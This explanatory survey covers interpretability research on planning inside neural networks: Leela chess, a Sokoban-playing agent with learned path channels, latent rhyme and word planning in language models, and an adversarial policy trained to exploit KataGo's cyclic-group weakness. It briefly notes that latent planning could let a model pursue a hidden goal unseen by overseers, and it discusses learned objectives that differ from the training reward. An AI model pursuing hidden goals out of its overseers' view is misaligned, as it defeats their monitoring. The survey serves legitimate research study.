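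Tests of the full engine are consistent with this. Given enough search, Leela solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search with the final layer's priors than with those from layer 13. Removing the final layer is not a good fix, because its priors help on puzzles the network already solves, and the network is about 600 Elo points weaker without it.

A network without a search program has nothing to correct the mistaken preference, so it goes directly into the output. Sandmann and colleagues expect similar conflicts in other models, and researchers have reported late layers overriding correct answers in language models too. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot find the right one. Testing only the output may underestimate what the model can do under different conditions, such as after a small intervention on its activations.

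The forgotten puzzles also show why finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. A researcher could apply Jenner and colleagues' methods to these 8,648 positions, find working look-ahead and often decode the correct follow-up, but the network does not play the winning move in any of them. Predicting the move also requires measuring what competes with the algorithm's answer in later layers.

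## Experiments on a Sokoban agent that plans without a search program

Leela's network learned to look ahead by training on targets that a search program produced. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play the puzzle game Sokoban without using a search program at any stage. Other researchers later found plans in such an agent's activations, changed those plans, and worked out much of how the agent forms them.

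### Why Sokoban requires planning

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and a box in a corridor can block the only route for another. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the player notices, so always pushing the nearest box to the nearest target often fails.

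The researchers trained the agent on 900,000 randomly generated levels and tested it on others, so memorized solutions are of little use. Sokoban also resembles the irregular mazes on which Vendrov expected internal search to be worthwhile.

### The agent and the first signs of planning

Guez and colleagues' network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent, meaning it keeps activations from one move to the next. The most studied version has three layers and about 1.29 million parameters. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates a square mainly from that square and its eight neighbors, using the same weights everywhere. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, in runs called "ticks", so it applies nine layers in sequence.

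The training is model-free, so the agent gets no simulator and no examples of good play. It tries moves, and training makes those that led to higher rewards more likely. In a replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. The network also has a value head, which helps with training but isn't used to choose moves.

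After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' DRC agent solved 99% of new levels of the easiest kind. A ResNet, an ordinary deep convolutional network, solved 96%, and three networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. Explicit search did better on the hardest levels when it had enough time. A larger DRC solved 80% of these levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in 10 hours.

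Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior, and one of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from more time. They froze the agent for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed ten times in a row, this raised the success rate by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve with the extra steps.

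Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps, and a slight decline beyond sixteen. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them, which often blocked the rest of the level. The extra steps evidently help the agent avoid greedy moves.

### Finding plans in the activations

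Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for calling the agent a planner. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained their own DRC agent and tested each condition in turn.

The researchers first trained probes to predict two facts about each square that a planner would need to represent: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The probes use the activations at the end of a move's computation. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers for one square of one layer and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

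As a control, Bush and colleagues trained probes of the same kind on the raw board. The probes on activations did far better. Adding the eight neighboring squares to the input helped the control probes a lot but barely improved the activation probes. The network therefore stores each part of the plan on the square where that part will happen, much as Leela's network does. When they drew the activation probe's predictions on the board as arrows, most arrows joined into routes from boxes to targets.

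The arrows also change from tick to tick. Chains of arrows grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several chains grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, a classic method that looks for a route from both ends. In some levels the network first draws a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In others it reassigns a box to a different target. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are selected cases rather than measurements.

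Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 levels, giving it 15 extra ticks to plan. Over those ticks, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the agent later did. They also tested copies of the network saved during early training and found that extra time began to help agents solve more levels once the probes could read their plans well.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans control behavior, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the routes are for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they are for pushing one box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then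 solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

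The effect of random directions on the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points, so some of them diverted the agent often. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, since random directions almost never produced it. After successful interventions, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

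These levels were made by hand and offered a simple choice. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change single moves in the hardest standard levels. Using their probe for box directions, they got the agent to follow one particular alternative 49.3% of the time, and at least one of the three alternatives 82.5% of the time. In many of the failures, the alternative move would have trapped a box. With the probe for the agent's own direction, they got it to follow at least one alternative only 20.7% of the time. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes and to use the agent's path to get from one push to the next. That would explain why changing the agent's path worked well in levels designed around a walk but poorly elsewhere.

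### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR AI, describes a level in which the agent paces at the start but solves the level more directly if it gets extra time before moving.

Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles to find out whether they were accidents. Most began within the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six free steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early ones. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed the same path afterward for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, and it improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at similar times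 in other levels.

The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still, and the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. Together, the results are good evidence that training rewarded most of the pacing because it gives the network more computation before an irreversible push.

### How the network extends and drops a path

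In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the weights that build these plans. They published a revised account as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). They found that a plan can be read without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are what they call path channels. A "box down" channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover the period from 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the earlier push has happened.

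Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels by erasing the information that selected channels had carried over from earlier moves. Erasing it from all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

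In one level that illustrates the procedure, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, either down and then right or right and then down.

1. The weights that read the board activate the first squares of both routes, at the box and at the target.
2. At each tick, other weights extend the active squares in a straight line, and more weakly around corners. They work forward from the box and backward from the target. Walls and targets stop the extension.
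3. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" now have similar strength. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other, so a small advantage grows until only one remains. The weights slightly favor "down", which breaks the tie.
4. The extension weights carry this result along the rest of the route, and the losing route fades.

When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

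The network uses the same extension weights to drop a blocked path. In a larger test level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. The wall produced strong negative activation, which spread back along the path to the junction. The other branch then became active and joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels, wherever a negative square seemed to have caused a plan to fade. The intervention kept the plan active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activation also has other uses.

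Four more agents trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and extension weights, and most showed the same clear pattern of inhibition. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another, and they report that moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether the agent has a separate objective

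*Pacing Outside the Box* presented the DRC agent as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself optimizes for a goal. The more cautious paper from the same year defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not do this. The researchers could predict the value head's output from the activations almost perfectly, but found no separate value for each plan. The probes probably measured the number of squares that the plan still had to cover.

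In the revised paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values had been in the path channels all along. The strength of an activation both marks a move and determines whether that move survives against competing moves. They therefore call the agent a real example of a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs from the training reward.

The best evidence of a difference comes from a level with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When the network started with both routes drawn except for their last two squares, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The training reward penalizes every step, but the path channels do not represent length. In ordinary play, the network chooses short routes because they connect first.

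This supports the claim that the agent compares plans by a standard of its own. It is weaker evidence that the agent has the kind of objective that matters most to Hubinger and colleagues, one that a researcher could find and examine apart from the planning, because the values are the same activations as the plan and the goal is spread over weights that start paths at targets and stop them at walls. In their own slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more modest phrase "sort of a value function". The interventions changed which way a box went, but none gave the agent a new goal, so they don't test for Wentworth's general-purpose search.

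### The learned procedure compared with MCTS

The agent's procedure has a counterpart for most parts of an AlphaZero-style search, but the parts work differently.

| Part | MCTS in AlphaZero | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored plans | A tree with a node for each position | Directions marked on the squares of a fixed grid |
| Rules of the game | Simulator code | Learned weights that extend a path to the next square |
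| Value of a move | Mean of the evaluations below it | Strength of the activation that marks it |
| Backtracking | Poor results lower a branch's score, and visits go elsewhere | Negative activation spreads back and erases the path |
| Final choice | Most visits | The strongest direction suppresses the others |
| Stopping | The visit budget runs out | Nine layers per move, plus any steps gained by pacing |

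The difference in storage has the largest consequences. A search tree stores a complete board for each possible future, so incompatible futures stay separate. The agent's grid holds pieces of several plans at once and treats each box separately, so the pieces can conflict. In one level, the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target. A tree also keeps rejected paths, but the agent overwrites them, so a researcher has to record the activations at every tick to know that they existed.

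More computation also helps the agent much less than it helps an engine. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. The network solved corridors up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many extra steps it got. The later analysis found that it failed because activation weakens as a path grows, and paths stop after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve corridors up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4 on a very large level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer backtrack.

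The levels that are hard for the agent do not seem to be the same ones that are hard for A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of extra steps the agent needed for a level had little relation to the number of positions A* had to examine.

### Limits on what this implies for language models

The experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an internal planner without search code or a teacher that searches. They do not show how often this happens in language models, and several features of the Sokoban agent made planning easier to learn or to find.

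Taufeeque and colleagues' slides compare the network with GPT-2 small, an early language model that has 124 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the network. The network has only 96 channels, so the researchers could inspect each one by hand, but about a fifth remain unexplained.

The Sokoban board is fully visible, and the network's activations have the same layout. Researchers knew that a plan would consist of pushes in four directions and could guess that each push would be stored at its square. A language model has no board to suggest where a planned step would be stored. Its future steps might be words, arguments or actions in a computer system, and a probe can test only for steps that somebody has thought to label. Planning backward also depends on seeing the goal from the start, as a Sokoban player does. The slides for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement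 Learning* report evidence that a DRC agent plans only forward in Mini PacMan, where ghosts move unpredictably. The kind of planning that training produces therefore seems to depend on the task, even with the same type of network.

Recurrence lets the agent reuse the same weights at the next step to continue and improve an unfinished plan, whereas a language model runs each layer only once in a forward pass. But a network can represent a plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe worked about as well on a ResNet, which has no memory between moves and so rebuilds its plan each time, mostly in its early and middle layers. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a ResNet. Such a network can't use extra steps, so a test that only gives a model more time wouldn't detect its planning.

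Finally, the agent has one fixed goal. FAR AI's work on Sokoban grew out of a simpler network that can connect any two points in a maze. *A recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this network as technically a learned optimizer, but one with too narrow a range of goals to reveal much about more capable ones. The Sokoban agent is similarly limited, since it accepts new arrangements of boxes and targets but no new kind of task. A language model takes its task from the prompt, and the Sokoban experiments don't show whether training would give it one planning procedure for many tasks or a separate set of habits for each.

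## Experiments on planning inside language models

Most experiments on planning inside language models use tasks in which one later word is easy to predict, such as the rhyme at the end of a couplet. Researchers test whether the activations represent that word several tokens before the model outputs it.

A probe's success at predicting future tokens from a model's activations is only weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the model needs no plan to produce them.

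Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt to predict details of the story a model was about to write, such as which animal would appear. The probes again worked well on some models.

Hanna and Ameisen then copied all the activations at the last token of one prompt into another prompt that led to a different animal. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the first prompt's animal. Every model did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change. The words before the animal were also generic. A phrase like "a small, curious" suits many animals besides a fox, so the model did not need to choose one before writing it.

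### A causal definition of latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. Suppose a model has read n tokens and its activations represent a later word or concept t. The model is planning if this representation meets two conditions.

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes in between.
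2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context in which t fits.

Their example of a case that meets only the first condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not affect the words before "Austin".

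This definition is weaker than the one Bush and colleagues used for the Sokoban agent, because it does not require the model to evaluate its plan. Planning of this kind still matters for safety, since a model that plans well in its activations could pursue a hidden goal without writing anything suspicious.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case of latent planning, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, and traced how the features influence one another. Lin and colleagues later used a similar approach on chess.

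The prompt was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these endings were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.

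Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing Haiku's features. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line with a different structure, ending in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a "green" feature taken from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but not at the other tokens they tried. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

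Haiku often ended the line with the injected word even when it didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote a line about a meadow's "verdant green". The word "verdant" leads up to "green", as backward planning requires.

These interventions are good evidence that Haiku can meet both conditions, but not that it usually does. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the substitute may have lacked the right features. The 70% figure is for the last word, and the evidence about the rest of the line is mostly examples.

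### "An accountant", step by step

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task requires planning only one word past the next. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model must write "an" before the noun.

1. The description activates features for accounting.
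2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters.
3. Those features activate others that promote "an".
4. The model outputs "an", and "accountant" comes next.

The full test had 458 descriptions, of which 105 needed "an". All five models were right on more than 80% of the cases that needed "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", accuracy on the "an" cases rose gradually through the middle sizes, and only the largest model got more than 80% of them right.

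A related task suggests that the small models have information about the upcoming noun but do not use it in time to choose the verb. Given a prompt saying that there were five dogs and four had left, they wrote "there are 1 dog", which has the correct number but the wrong verb.

Hanna and Ameisen tested what the planning features cause by setting them to zero in cases that a model had answered correctly, which lowered the probability of "an". When they multiplied the same features by five in cases that a model had failed, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Boosting random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default. The "an" cases are therefore similar to the chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, since simple habits give the wrong answer in both.

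Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, to test whether an "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped, so most of the influence passes through later features.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. That is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the same kind of mechanism also appears.

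Mid-sized models seem to have the mechanism but do not always activate it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded. The ability also varies with the task. On a Spanish version, in which the model must choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with those common in training, rather than developing a single planning mechanism.

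### Little backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets

A couplet requires the model to look further ahead. The largest of the five models completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme, but it usually wrote most of the second line without taking the rhyme into account. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

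At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

To test whether the changed words helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it again, still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones, so the plan had changed the line without making the rhyme more likely.

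The models showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. A feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the openings of simple stories, the largest model sometimes produced a suitable phrase leading up to the word. Only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the wording to fit it.

### Where the rhyme is stored, and where the model uses it

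In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked which token holds the information that decides the rhyme. They tested 14 open models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the tokens after it, and in each family this advantage was largest in the biggest model. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

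Many of these models would seem to plan at the line break if we had only the probe results. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, for example one with "fear" in place of "fright". The table shows how often the model's line ended in the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
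|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information stored at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, changes to the last word stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, and changes to the line break started to affect it. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the route through those heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the small sample can't explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models.

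### Why the rhyme studies disagree

After testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What's the Plan?* that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is a universal mechanism. This is a much stronger conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen's. For each pair of rhymes, Maar and colleagues averaged the activations over many first lines with each ending, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations of a new line. In nearly all the models, this changed the rhyme about as reliably as the models rhymed on their own.

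Researchers tested backward planning by deleting a couplet's first line and the last word of its second line, then having the model fill in the missing word. In all the models, the word fit the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models filled in a word with that rhyme at a similar rate.

Differences between models explain part of the variation in results. Maar and colleagues found that changes at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result for the model both teams tested. Haiku also responds to changes at the line break. Size alone can't be the reason, since a model with 9 billion parameters shows the effect and one with 70 billion does not.

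The disagreement about backward planning has to come from something else, because the 23 models include Qwen3. The tests differ in two relevant ways. Maar and colleagues' test counts even very short plans. If a line reads "bathed in golden", most models will add "light" without seeing the first line, even if the model that wrote it chose the rhyme only three words before the end. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line, and such strong steering could hide a small benefit from the wording.

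Both results would make sense if open models mostly prepare a rhyme over the last few words of a line. Maar and colleagues' closer study of Gemma2 9B supports this explanation. In four couplets, two attention heads carried 59% to 93% of the effect of steering, and they mattered mostly toward the end of the line.

The studies also differ on what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues treat successful steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui attribute the same behavior to the model attending back to the rhyme word whenever it is needed. Their description seems more accurate for early layers, where the activations hold little more than the word itself. Replacing "fright" with "fear" there is almost the same as editing the prompt, which would also change the rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning, because a line break has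 no sound of its own and the model must have put the rhyme information there.

A similar difference explains why the two studies report different model sizes at which planning appears to begin. Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in models with as few as 1 billion parameters by steering them toward another noun. Hanna and Ameisen's threshold of 14 billion parameters is for getting "an" right without steering.

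These models are all much weaker than the strongest ones now in use. Larger models planned better in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so current models may plan better than these did.

### How much of a chain of reasoning is fixed in advance

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a model's activations might determine the answer long before it appears in the text. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every point in such texts to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

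In the Parity task, the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The smaller model works through the list in writing. After the fourth-, third- and second-last digits, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. The larger model showed the same pattern. In a task about whether two points in a network are connected, the probe could likewise identify the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

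On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression rather than the result of reasoning in the activations. They also had Qwen3-32B answer immediately whenever the early signal was confident. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the questions in one common-sense test and on none of the Parity questions, and average accuracy across the tasks hardly changed.

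The probes were also poor at predicting the length of the reasoning. Parity was an exception, but in that task the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the list, which is available to the model from the start.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead. The Parity result supports a narrower conclusion. The last digit can reverse the answer, so the model could compute the answer early only by counting the whole list in its activations, which it evidently does not do. It may still have planned from the start to go through the list digit by digit. The probes did predict tokens further ahead in such regular tasks than in others. The study includes no interventions, and a probe may fail because the information is in a form it cannot read.

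### Agents that represent the better move and choose another

An agent that takes many actions has more reason to plan than a model finishing a line of verse. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, acting as agents in a small maze and a simulated web shop. In the maze, the agent sees only the four neighboring squares and has to remember the rest. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares, and the weakest reached the goal on only 12.6% of the maps.

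For each possible move, the researchers calculated the shortest remaining distance to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. They trained a probe to read these distances from the model's activations. In 34% to 58% of the positions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the agent chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the agent chose the best move but the probe ranked another one first. In the web shop, the probe was right and the agent wrong in about 40% to 44% of the decisions.

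This resembles the forgotten chess puzzles, in which Leela's network represents a winning line but plays something else. The evidence is weaker here because the activations also contain an accurate map of the maze, and a probe trained on correct distances may compute part of the ranking from that map. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction had little effect on the agent's choices.

Luo and colleagues got better results by measuring how the activations change when the values of the moves change, and adding that difference instead. This shifted the agents' choices mainly when applied in late layers. When they used the probe to choose which move to favor, the weakest agent's success rate in the maze rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two gained 6 and 9 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from a rule in the controller that replaced moves into known walls. The probe was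 also trained on correct distances, so the improvement does not show that the agents normally rely on such values.

### The planned word compared with a search tree

A search tree stores several possible futures, a value for each, and the opponent's likely replies. The experiments on language models have found something like the first two, but not both in the same system.

The clearest alternatives are the words "rabbit" and "habit", which are both active before Haiku begins its line. Suppressing one makes Haiku end the line with the other. They resemble the moves a policy head proposes more than the branches of a search tree, because there is no evidence that Haiku composes a line for each word and compares the two lines.

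Evidence on whether models represent alternatives in longer plans is mixed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations hold about a correct path that the model does not take. On a short path-finding task, a model trained in the ordinary way held 7.6 times as much information about that path as about an unrelated one. On a longer version of the task, the ratio was only 1.45.

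Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that such results are hard to interpret, because the prompt describes all the paths and a probe may be reading traces of it. A probe that can tell which path the model chose may also identify the remaining one by elimination. To rule out this shortcut, Sion built pairs of small symbolic worlds. The model's choice and the two unchosen options are the same in both worlds, but a different unchosen option leads onward in each. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance, though Sion stresses that this does not prove the information is absent.

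The values that Luo and colleagues found are for the next action. They summarize how far away the goal is, but they do not show that the agent represents the route to it. Values also guide a tree search, whereas these agents often ignored the option with the higher value.

A model writing a couplet chooses every word itself, so nothing in the task corresponds to an opponent's replies in chess. For an agent, the counterpart would be the reactions of a website or a user, but none of these experiments looked for predictions of those reactions inside the model. There is also little evidence that Leela's chess network represents the opponent's replies, since patching the square of the reply had little effect.

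### What carried over from the game networks

Probes, activation patching, steering and tracing single attention heads work on language models much as they do on chess networks. Researchers can also compare what a probe can decode with what an intervention can change, as they did with chess networks, and this comparison produced the most useful result in Ma and Rui's study.

Researchers studying planning in language models had no engine to supply the correct line and no board on which to look for a plan. Instead, they had to construct tasks with a predictable later word and search for the token where the model stores it. Large dictionaries of features help because researchers don't have to guess every relevant concept in advance, but people still have to label the features, and some plans may have no corresponding feature.

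Backward planning also needed a new kind of test. Leela's network outputs a single move, so Jenner and colleagues only had to measure whether a future move affected the present one. A language model writes a series of words on the way to its goal, and researchers have to judge whether those words prepare for it. No engine can score this, so Maar and colleagues used the model's own guess at a missing word, while Hanna and Ameisen read some of the outputs and judged them by hand.

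## Attacks on Go engines and on reasoning language models

Leela's search corrects many of its network's mistakes, including cases where late layers override a winning sacrifice, because the value head evaluates the resulting positions correctly. An attacker can look for positions that the value head also gets wrong. Researchers trained programs to steer the Go engine KataGo into such positions, then measured how often the attack still worked as KataGo searched more. Others have measured how often attacks on language models still work as the models write more reasoning.

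### Training an adversary against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Connected stones of one color form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and a player who loses a large group may lose the game because of it.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player meant only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. The victim was the strongest KataGo network of 2022, and it stayed fixed while the adversary trained. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, with three changes.

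1. It played its training games against the victim instead of itself, and learned only from its own turns.
2. Its search used the normal selection rule for its own moves but drew the victim's moves from KataGo's policy head. The tree therefore followed the replies KataGo was likely to make, not the best replies.
3. It began with random weights against an early version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or gave KataGo more visits.

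A Go game ends when both players pass in turn, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. But the trick stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits per move, and a simple rule against passing too early also defeated it. Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

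### The cyclic weakness

This adversary first builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%.

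Training the second adversary took 14% of KataGo's own training computation. The table shows how often it won.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Without the passing rule | No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| Without the passing rule | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
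| Without the passing rule | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Without the passing rule | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points or more, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance.

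The adversary is bad at Go. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a team member who was new to Go beat it. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific error rather than through greater skill. Self-play can leave such an error in place because the engine's opponent, though equally strong, has the same error and cannot punish it.

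Other engines have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero (a Go program, separate from Leela Chess Zero) and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, another Go program. It had never trained against either, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent.

People can use the attack more flexibly. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack against several more programs.

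### Where the error lies

A natural explanation is that the network evaluates the ring incorrectly, so the search fills its tree with wrong values until the capture is close. The experiments mostly support this.

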